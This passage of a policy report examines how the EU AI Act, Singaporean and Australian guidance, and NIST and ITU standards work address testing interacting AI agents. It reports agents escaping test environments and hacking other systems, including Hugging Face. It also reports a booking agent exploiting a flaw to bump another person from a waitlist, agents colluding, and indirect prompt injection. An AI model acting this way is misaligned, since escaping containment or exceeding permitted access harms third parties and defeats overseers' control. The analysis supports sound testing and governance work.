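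Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. This rule applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market, and it targets "possibly biased outputs". It is unclear whether an agent learns in this sense when its memory grows but its model stays fixed. Nannini and colleagues treat accumulated memory as a form of the "adaptiveness" in Article 3, which supports a broad reading. Even on that reading, the rule would not fit the case of the AI Village's non-existent mailing list well, because the belief that the list existed was false but not obviously biased.

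Accuracy, which the provider has to declare in the instructions for use, presents similar difficulties. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many agent tasks have no single correct answer to score against. Their example is an agent that divides limited housing assistance among applicants and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. The difficulties extend beyond agents. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

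### What the draft standards add

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into methods. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. According to Nannini and colleagues, in early 2026 only the quality-management standard had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards for Article 9 (prEN 18228) and for accuracy and robustness under Article 15 (prEN 18229-2) were still confidential working drafts.

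The draft standards do not use "agent" as a formal category. The risk-management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and the cybersecurity draft treats open-ended code execution as a risk. Both provisions concern a single system, so neither provides a test of how two systems interact. Nannini and colleagues could not quote the confidential drafts and partly inferred from the Act what the standards would have to contain, so their account is weak evidence of what the final texts will require. They also cite a prediction by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

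Even when finished, the standards may not define how well a system must perform. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standard on accuracy provides metrics and methods but no minimum score for passing. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had shortened the procedure for the six most delayed drafts. The finished standards will still need to be cited in the Official Journal.

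### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to the model inside an agent, whatever the agent does. The model's provider must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", carry out adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. Agents can affect whether a model falls under these rules, because the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it designates models with systemic risk.

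The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet this duty. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in the nine months of drafting. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can also show compliance by other adequate means.

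The Omnibus states that codes such as this one "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates one. Providers can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate. The Code therefore gives a signatory a recognised way to argue that it complies, but a harmonised standard would give it a stronger legal position.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists model tendencies that could cause them, including colluding or failing to coordinate with other AI systems. Evaluations must show what a model can do with tools and supporting software, and be open-ended enough to reveal emergent properties. For example, a provider might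 give an agent a long task and watch how its behaviour changes as conditions change.

The Code does not prescribe a method for testing collusion or miscoordination. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or consistent with the "state of the art", and then justify their choices. Two providers could therefore both claim to have tested for collusion after running very different experiments. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code only lists options for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify agents and rules for how they communicate. Nugteren describes techniques for these ecosystems as a requirement, but the first reading is more convincing because the Code calls for safeguards that suit each provider's own risks.

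Nugteren's main criticism is that testing one model's tendencies cannot detect behaviour that exists only when models interact. As evidence, Nugteren cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each model alone. But the study concerns people who combine models on purpose, not agents that fail together by accident.

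The criticism is also slightly too strong. A provider can put several copies of its own model in one environment, as the Tampere researchers did when they measured unprompted coordination, and can add a rival's model if it is publicly available. But it cannot reproduce the instructions, tools and memory that thousands of customers will give their agents.

### Enforcement and the reported investigations

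The Act does not require a regulator's approval before an AI system goes on sale. In most cases, providers assess their own compliance, and authorities can check it later. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

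The Commission's AI Office will also supervise many AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. National authorities will usually supervise the rest, such as a hiring tool that one company builds on another's model. The AI Office's capacity is a concern because it had only about 125 staff in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR, an independent evaluator, employs 30 people to work almost entirely on the risks of agents.

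The first major use of these powers may concern agents. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

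Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This exemption helps the companies if the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, but much less if the models were already on sale.

Two textual arguments support the other side. Article 2 withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks an outside system has certainly affected the real world. The companies could answer that they planned a contained test and that an accident does not turn it into a real-world one. The Commission could also point to the duty in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt, though the companies could reply that it binds them only once a model is on the market.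 The outcome matters for multi-agent testing because the most dangerous experiments usually take place before release.

### Three hiring agents from one provider

Suppose a company sells employers a hiring pipeline in which one agent screens CVs, a second ranks the candidates, and a third schedules interviews with the top ten. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents like these as high-risk under Annex III. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the three agents would form one system, even though the scheduling agent might look like a harmless calendar tool on its own.

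The provider will therefore have to test the whole pipeline against thresholds set in advance. Suppose the screening agent records "3" for a candidate's notice period in months, and the ranking agent reads the 3 as years of experience. Each agent could pass its own test, but a test that compares the final invitations with the original CVs could find the error. Article 15 also covers such an error, because it is an inconsistency within the system.

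These duties do not bind the provider until 2 December 2027. A pipeline already on the market by then can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. For now, the Act's only testing duty here applies to the provider of the underlying model, and only if that model has systemic risk.

Even full compliance would not solve the problem in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, because a provider cannot tell from testing its own pipeline how many of the applicants the pipeline rejects are also rejected everywhere else.

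### Two firms' agents that bargain

The Act requires much less when an insurer's agent bargains with a repairer's agent over the price of fixing a car. Annex III does not list this use, and its entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Articles 9 and 15 would therefore not apply to either agent, even after December 2027. Article 55 might require the providers of the underlying models to consider collusion, but nobody has to test the two agents together.

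Suppose an employer's recruitment agent negotiates with a job-matching firm's agent over which candidates to interview. Even if both agents were classed as high-risk, neither provider would have to put its agent into a joint test or share its results. Each would have to consider foreseeable risks from the other agent and make its own agent resilient. The Act also requires providers to analyse interactions with other systems after a sale, but Nugteren finds no mechanism for them to share what they learn. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports also assumes a single system is responsible.

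Scholars disagree about how serious these gaps are. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the Act for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and *Mind The Gap* adds that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when an agent has several makers. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle because it regulates what a system does, whatever its architecture. They say a provider should begin with a full inventory of its agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. But they also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

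The optimistic view works well for the hiring pipeline, where one provider can list every agent and test them together. It works poorly for the bargaining agents because the insurer can list the repairer's agent as a connected system, but listing it does not give the insurer access to that agent or the power to require a joint test.

Some of the gap may be for other laws to fill. Nugteren accepts that competition law may work better against agents that behave like a cartel. For other interaction risks, Nugteren wants practical pilots first, and then harmonised standards that include protocols for testing several providers' agents in one sandbox. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, which could host some of these pilots, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises. An insurer and a repairer that build their agents on other companies' models would generally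 have to look for a national sandbox instead.

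## What government guidance recommends

Singapore's government advises firms to test their agents both individually and together, which the EU's AI Act does not explicitly call for. This voluntary advice appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which digital minister Josephine Teo launched at Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, presents the framework as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June.

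The framework recommends that firms limit what their agents can do, decide who is accountable for them, test and monitor the system, and tell users what they need to know. Testing is one of several safeguards, and IMDA often prefers a hard limit. For example, it advises firms to block an agent's access to a dangerous tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. Blocking access also reduces the testing needed, because the tester only has to check that the block works.

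### The multi-agent risks in Singapore's framework

Version 1.5 added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. Like Hammond and colleagues, IMDA divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In its example of conflict, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent could score well against its own goal, so the firm would probably notice the problem only if it ran both on the same complaint.

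Agents that share memory and intermediate results may accidentally log sensitive data or pass it to a less secure agent. A firm may also lose track of its agents as they multiply. IMDA calls this "agent sprawl" and recommends giving each agent its own identity and tracking all of them centrally. Testers need a central record too, so that they know which agents exist.

IMDA is cautious about calling these risks new, and notes that researchers are still studying whether multi-agent systems differ in kind from single agents. Its list cites an earlier report by the Gradient Institute, and the Australian study of August 2026 is a follow-up to that report. Agreement between the Singaporean and Australian documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

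In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises firms to use several agents with narrow rules instead of one with unrestricted access. This involves a trade-off, because each extra agent adds interactions that can go wrong. To reduce that risk, IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and that firms limit shared memory. Removing shared memory would have closed the channel the Tampere agents used to coordinate. Structured messages would do less to prevent misread handoffs, because a correctly formatted amount can still be wrong.

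### What to test before release

IMDA lists four things to test, which are easy to translate into the insurer's terms:

- **Task execution:** whether a claim ends in the correct payment.
- **Policy compliance:** whether the agents follow the insurer's procedures and ask a person for approval when they should.
- **Tool use:** whether each agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs.
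- **Robustness:** whether the system copes with errors and unusual cases, such as an unreadable invoice.

The tester should examine the whole workflow, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls, because agents can take an unsafe step and still make the correct payment. IMDA then recommends testing the multi-agent system as a whole. It suggests checking whether agents compete with each other and how a compromised agent affects the others. For instance, the insurer could make the intake agent send false claim data and see whether the assessment agent detects it.

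This advice on joint testing is a single sentence. It does not specify how long the agents should interact, which combinations to try or how to score the result, so two firms could both follow it and run tests of very different quality.

IMDA recommends that the test environment mirror real use as closely as possible, with the same tools and outside connections. But an agent with working tools can do real damage during a test, so the firm has to weigh realism against that risk. For example, Chee reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) that after escaping from their test environment, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete their task.

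IMDA also advises firms to repeat their tests, use varied data and make small changes to the inputs, since an agent may respond differently to the same case. These tests are meant to catch rare failures, especially harmful ones, but IMDA doesn't specify how many runs to do. If the insurer's system makes a serious error on one claim in 1,000, a test of 300 independent claims will miss it about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The insurer would need to test about 3,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

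IMDA suggests scoring long runs by checking structured tool calls automatically and having a language model or a person assess free-form reasoning. Someone still has to review the whole run, because a pattern across several steps may not be visible in any single step.

The framework sets no pass mark, so each firm decides whether the risk that remains after testing is tolerable. That is understandable in a document that covers everything from meeting schedulers to payment systems, but it means a firm can follow all the advice and still release a system that another firm would reject.

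### Tests and limits in the case studies

The framework's case studies give a better idea of what firms and agencies do in practice. In one, Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. One use was testing the safety of other companies' chatbots. An attacker could set up a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, so the testers tried that attack. IMDA reports that the agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses.

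Of the case studies, this one comes closest to testing two AI systems from different owners, although a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. It also shows that a firm can prepare for unknown counterparties by building a hostile one. The testers suggested limiting the agent to approved websites, among other controls.

The same project tested agents that helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. These records helped the testers work out what to fix. But IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the records are more useful for suggesting a cause than for proving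 it.

Another case study concerns City Developments Limited, a property company whose internal system uses several steps to answer employees' business questions. The company worried that the system might reveal data to people without permission to see it. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested all 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business areas. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions. For example, an employee cleared only for property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

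A test like this can find a leak even if no one knows which part of the system caused it, which is useful when a vendor built some of the parts. But it compares only the answers that reach the user, so it would miss restricted data that one agent passed to another if the final answer left it out.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents from several software vendors. Each vendor has tested its agents within its own platform, but IMDA explains that nobody may have exhaustively tested what happens when the agents act across platforms. MSD therefore confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's platform by default. This is sensible for a firm that cannot arrange a joint test, though it gives up some of the benefit of connecting the agents. It also depends on MSD's control over the software it buys, which an insurer does not have over a customer's personal AI assistant.

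Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has a much more connected system, with 26 agents that work across almost all of its functions. When it built Howard, an agent that talks to outsiders, it had the internal agents select a set of data for Howard to use. Employees check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. IMDA presents these measures as controls and describes no test of the agents together. Such a test would be worthwhile because Howard's safety depends partly on the data the internal agents select. If the company tested Howard only with a clean set of data, it could miss a mistake in that selection.

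### Releasing agents in stages

IMDA treats testing before release as a baseline, because miscoordination and emergent behaviour may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. It therefore recommends a gradual release, which can begin with trained users, a short list of approved tools, or internal systems where mistakes matter less. It also recommends that firms monitor the agents throughout and review changes to them.

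GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, used all three limits when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. It first tested the assistants for common failures and attacks. Then it gave them only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems. It did not let the assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to use approved MCP connections, and had a red team attack these safeguards.

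By version 1.5, GovTech was starting a second phase, which would extend the assistants to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. Because people in the first phase were getting too many approval requests, GovTech let users choose a sandbox in which agents could run some commands without asking each time.

A staged release limits the damage from failures that the tests missed, but it is less useful for finding failures that depend on scale. For example, an insurer that tries its system with 100 customers will learn little about what happens when thousands of personal assistants file storm claims within a minute.

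### Singapore's testing kit for agents

Singapore promised guidelines for testing agents when it launched the framework in January, and published them on 14 October 2026 as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. The kit extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which deferred testing of agents to future work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* says the older kit is voluntary and covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Unlike the framework, the older kit also advises firms on how to decide what score is good enough.

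AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) outlines the new kit's four steps. A firm identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and logs, and then keeps monitoring and retesting. According to Chee, the checks cover which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

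One incident that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited at the launch involved someone in Australia who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place, and not the steps the agent took, could have counted this as a success.

The kit's name refers to agentic systems, which under the framework's definition can contain one or more agents. But Chee and AsiaOne describe checks on what an agent does, and neither mentions testing how agents affect one another. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo said that tests of agentic systems must account for the complexity of multiple agents and examine how the system coordinates its steps. She also said that standards for what counts as good enough were at a very early stage.

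Industry practice seems to be at a similar stage. After a meeting of more than 100 practitioners, the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, concluded that methods for testing agents were still evolving. It found benchmarks more useful for checking individual components than for judging the final application. This is consistent with evidence that chains of agents can produce bad results even when their components are good.

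The foundation has also accredited five firms to test AI applications: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and, as AsiaOne explains, recognises only specific competencies. An insurer that wants a particular kind of test would therefore have to check that the firm's accreditation covers it. IMDA thanks all of the firms except Vulcan for feedback or case studies that helped shape the framework. These four firms know the work well, but they also stand to gain if governments recommend more testing.

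More changes are likely. A week before the launch, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks as agents became more autonomous.

### Australia's advice for each governance setting

Singapore advises testing agents together, which requires someone to be able to assemble them. IMDA acknowledges that this is harder when the agents span different organisations, especially if a firm cannot see inside the other's system. The Australian study *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* starts from that difficulty.

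Reid and colleagues wrote the study for the Australian government, which does not guarantee its accuracy. They offer it as a way for firms to decide what they can control. A firm identifies its governance setting, chooses controls that suit that setting, and decides whether to deploy the system at all. The study also identifies who can act on each risk it examines.

Under single governance, the firm itself governs all the agents, so the insurer can follow all of Singapore's advice for its own three. It must still follow that advice if it later connects them to outsiders, because Reid and colleagues treat the risks and controls as cumulative from one setting to the next.

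In federated governance, new failures come from conflicting incentives, and the controls depend on the rules the firms share. For example, if the insurer and the repairer met through an online marketplace, its operator could require a joint test for entry.

The study does not cover deliberate rule-breaking, such as a repairer submitting an honest agent for the joint test and then deploying a different one. The insurer would need some way to confirm that the agent it deals with is the one it tested. Reid and colleagues say their controls depend on things that are still missing, including standards for identifying agents.

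Open governance leaves a firm with the least control. Reid and colleagues distinguish a firm that tightly restricts its agent from one whose general-purpose agent deals freely with others. The first approach resembles MSD's. If the insurer's agent accepts only a claim form and can never negotiate, the insurer has far fewer interactions to test. Under the second approach, safety depends largely on public infrastructure and collective action, because some failures appear only across a whole population of agents. Reid and colleagues also identify risks that no existing organisation is placed to handle, so that policymakers can judge whether to intervene.

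Reid and colleagues also count multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods. A firm can therefore accept the Singaporean advice to test its agents together and still lack a well-established way of doing it.

### Testing criteria for Australian agencies

The Australian government gives its own agencies more detailed instructions on testing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* contains two criteria that agencies "must" meet and two that they "should" meet. It is addressed to agencies, so it creates no duty for a private insurer. It covers AI systems in general and does not mention interacting agents, but several of its methods would suit multi-agent systems.

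The first "must" concerns bias in the testing process. Agencies have to keep formal test data separate from development data, give testers and developers some independence from each other, and review the tests. They should write test cases from the requirements before they build the system. In a multi-agent system, writing the tests first would stop developers from defining success as whatever their agents already do.

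The second concerns how to decide whether a system has passed. The Digital Transformation Agency notes that one run may not be enough for a system whose output varies, so testers may need to repeat a case and set thresholds. They can also compare the system with a reference, such as an earlier version or the manual process it replaces. For example, the insurer could give the same claims to its agents and to human assessors.

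Another option, metamorphic testing, suits tasks without a known correct answer. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. If the insurer only reorders the documents in a claim, for example, the payment should stay the same. This partly answers Gardhouse and colleagues' objection that many agent tasks have no single correct answer to score against, but a system that underpays both versions by the same amount will still pass.

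The two "should" criteria concern how much of the system the tests cover. One suggestion is combinatorial testing, which samples from a set of conditions too large to test in full. If the insurer handles four types of claim, four types of policy and four payment methods, there are 64 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 claims can include every pairing of any two conditions, but it leaves 48 full combinations untested and may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are present. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies to record the assumptions behind any simulated environment and how closely it matches the real world. That record would be especially useful to an insurer that tests its agents against a simulated version of a repairer's agent.

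| Document | Status | What to test | Method named | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, framework version 1.5 | Voluntary guidance, May 2026 | Task execution, policy compliance, tool use and robustness, with agents tested singly and together | Repeated runs on varied data in a realistic environment | None; the firm judges the remaining risk |
| IMDA, kit for language-model applications | Voluntary guidance | Five common risks of such applications | A method for each risk | Advice on choosing one |
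| Singapore's kit for agentic systems, as described by Chee and AsiaOne | Government guidance, October 2026 | Agents' actions, permissions and safeguards | Four steps, from identifying risks to retesting | None reported |
| Reid and colleagues | Commissioned study, August 2026, with no policy commitment | Risks from interactions between agents | Controls matched to the governance setting | The firm decides whether to deploy |
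| Digital Transformation Agency, *Statement 26* | Criteria for Australian government agencies | AI systems in general | Repeated runs, reference systems, metamorphic and combinatorial tests | The agency defines its own |

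## Technical standards and certification schemes

Singapore advises firms to test their agents together but does not say how. A technical standard could specify which tests to run, how often to run them and how to score the results. So far, most standards work on agents covers how to build and secure them.

A design requirement specifies what a system must contain, such as a log or a limit on permissions, while a test requirement specifies what the firm must demonstrate and how. For an insurer's claims system, a design requirement might be that the payment agent has its own login. A test requirement might be to send the system 300 claims with forged approvals and show that it pays none. An assessor can check the login in minutes, but a system that meets this requirement can still pay the wrong amounts.

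### NIST's control overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems of any kind. A control overlay adapts that catalogue to one technology or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

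NIST's catalogue of security controls includes penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a system. Each organisation decides how often to test and which systems to include. An overlay for multi-agent systems could require testing every three months and specify that it cover the assembled agents, including their shared memory. This would turn a general control into a system-level test requirement, though NIST has not proposed this requirement.

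NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development. NIST had posted no multi-agent draft when it last updated the project page on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text there was an annotated outline from January 2026, an earlier stage than a first public draft. It covers predictive AI, such as software that reviews CVs or credit applications.

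NIST had hoped to issue its first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and to take one use case at a time. At that pace, a finished multi-agent overlay is probably some way off. The overlays are voluntary.

The project used to be called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". NIST renamed it after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's use of the term includes software that sorts CVs, although superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. NIST has not altered its older documents, so both names remain in use.

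NIST's description of the multi-agent use case, which refers to agents "working in concert" that "operate cooperatively", may also limit what the overlay covers. The insurer's intake, assessment and payment agents fit this description, but its assessment agent does not fit it well when bargaining over a price with a repairer's agent. The description dates from January, and NIST could still broaden it.

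The overlays also aim only to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they do not target every kind of failure. An assessment agent that reveals a driver's back injury to a repairer has breached confidentiality. But when two repairers' agents learn to keep prices high, all the information may still be secure. A misread handoff is harder to classify, because the payment can be wrong even though nobody tampered with the message.

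### NIST's agent initiative

In February 2026, NIST began a broader programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. The research is meant to produce security evaluations that inform protocol design and help consumers compare agents. NIST promised guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead".

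The law firm Pillsbury interprets the initiative as covering both reliable interaction between different vendors' agents and methods for testing agents. A standard that covered both would provide much of what the insurer needs. NIST's publications since then have mostly been preparatory work for such a standard.

In January, the programme's lead body, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already asked for advice on how to measure and improve the security of agents, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies for NIST in May, in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices remain relevant but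 need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help firms share information and promote standards. The summary is useful evidence of what respondents wanted, but it contains no new measurements of agents.

By October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation. Its definition of an agent system expressly includes several sub-agents coordinated by software, and an incident can involve more than one agent.

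Two of the practices come close to test requirements: developers should validate the monitors that watch their agents, and after an incident they should verify that containment works before they resume. A firm that runs a large multi-agent test needs both safeguards, given that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. They make a test safer to run but do not provide a method for finding miscoordination or collusion.

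Two drafts followed in November. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately. Comments are due by 18 December.

A shared vocabulary makes red-team results easier to compare. Suppose one team attacks an insurer with a forged invoice and no inside knowledge, while another attacks it after reading its assessment agent's instructions. If both report only that "the attack failed", a reader cannot tell that the second result is much stronger evidence of security. A classification of attacks cannot cover failures that need no attacker, such as the AI Village's four-day search for a mailing list that never existed.

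The other draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, which usually means the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. An uplift study might compare how well people do a task with and without the system. This differs from testing how several agents affect one another.

### Design requirements for connected agents

In replies to NIST's request, industry most often recommended design requirements that combine narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, and controls that operate while the agent runs. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, reports this finding from a review of the more than 80 substantive comments.

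**Identity.** Many of the companies and standards groups that replied want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited authority that its owner can withdraw within moments. NIST had also put out a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation for comment by April, and in October Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on a NIST blog.

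Such credentials could help the insurer confirm that a repairer's agent is the one it tested, but only if they identify the agent's version and configuration as well as its owner. Otherwise, the repairer could replace the agent's model and keep the credential. The joint test would then no longer be informative, because the choice of model largely determined whether agents coordinated in the Tampere experiment.

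HAI.AI's JACS, one of the projects among the respondents, adds cryptographic signatures to agents' messages so that the receiver can check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature does not correct the sender's own mistakes, such as the intake agent mistaking a customer's estimate for a repairer's quote, but it does make them easier to trace.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share its operating system's kernel, so an agent that breaks into the kernel may reach the others, whereas each virtual machine has its own kernel. Virtual machines are a good way to stop one compromised agent from taking over the others' software, but agents in separate machines can still mislead each other through the messages they are supposed to exchange.

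Respondents generally ranked indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an invoice. Two policy organisations cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore want at least one layer of ordinary software outside the model that applies fixed rules regardless of the model's output.

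The insurer could write such a rule to block any payment larger than the assessed amount. A tester can check this rule much more thoroughly than an agent's judgement, because the same input always gives the same result. But the rule would not stop a payment that matches a wrong assessment. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, recommends combining fixed controls with defences that can reason about the situation. The Forum also identifies a gap in guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely.

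### China's testbed and the ITU

Chinese bodies have approached testing more directly. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes two projects. MIIT/TC1, a technical committee of China's industry ministry, has started work on a standard for the general security requirements of agents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, has built a "Trusted Agent Testbed".

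The testbed supports four kinds of test: protocol verification, benchmarks, collaboration and security. Protocol verification appears to be a conformance test, and a benchmark normally scores agents on a fixed set of tasks, so neither has to involve agents affecting each other's behaviour. The collaboration test is the most relevant to emergent behaviour, but its value depends on what it measures.

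The label "collaboration test" means little without the scoring rule, because testers could use it for different measurements. One tester could count how often a group of agents finishes a shared task, which would be easy to score but could favour agents that leak information. Another could plant an error in one agent's output and see whether the others catch it. A third could check whether each agent understood what it received. The same agents might do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

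CAICT built its common testbed partly to lower the cost of testing and make coordination more efficient. In federated governance, a neutral testbed of this kind could let an insurer and a repairer test their agents together without either hosting the other's, though they would still need to agree on who sees the results.

ITU's report divides the risks into three layers: the single agent, its connection to tools, and collaboration between agents. At the collaboration layer, the risks include impostors, such as hostile drones that pose as members of a swarm, and attackers who change the agents' goals. The report also gives an example with no attacker, in which agents that control traffic lights and self-driving cars pursue conflicting goals and make congestion worse.

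The report recommends that security standards for multi-agent systems start with individual agents. This order makes sense for permissions and logins, which a firm has to set for each agent anyway, but less sense for tests, because some problems appear only when agents interact. For example, traffic-light agents and cars can each perform well alone and cause congestion only when they share a road.

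ITU's report also makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to state the constraints on an agent before it acts. The firm would need a model of the system in which the agent operates, a definition of safe behaviour within that model, and evidence from the agent that its action meets the definition. The proposal responds to a predicted "crisis of review", in which agents produce work faster than the people responsible for it can check. The report predicts that those people will either hold everything up or approve it without looking. According to the report, agents cannot be relied on to check themselves or each other.

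Civil engineers already work this way, with physical models of a bridge, limits on the load it may carry, and design files that show it stays within those limits. For the insurer, the model might describe how a claim becomes a payment. The safety rule might be that no payment exceeds the policy limit and that every payment corresponds to one assessed claim. The payment agent would then have to produce the claim, the assessment and the policy before it could send money.

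This would work well for rules about a single payment under the insurer's control. It is much harder to apply to bargaining, because the model would have to include the other side. Engineers know a lot about how steel behaves under load, but the insurer may know almost nothing about how a repairer's agent will respond to an offer, and the repairer can change the agent at any time.

### Certificates and industry guides

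Firms can already show customers that they comply with private or international schemes. Respondents to NIST cited several frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A firm can be certified as following this standard, but the certificate covers its policies, responsibilities and processes for handling risk, so it does not mean that anyone has run the firm's agents together.

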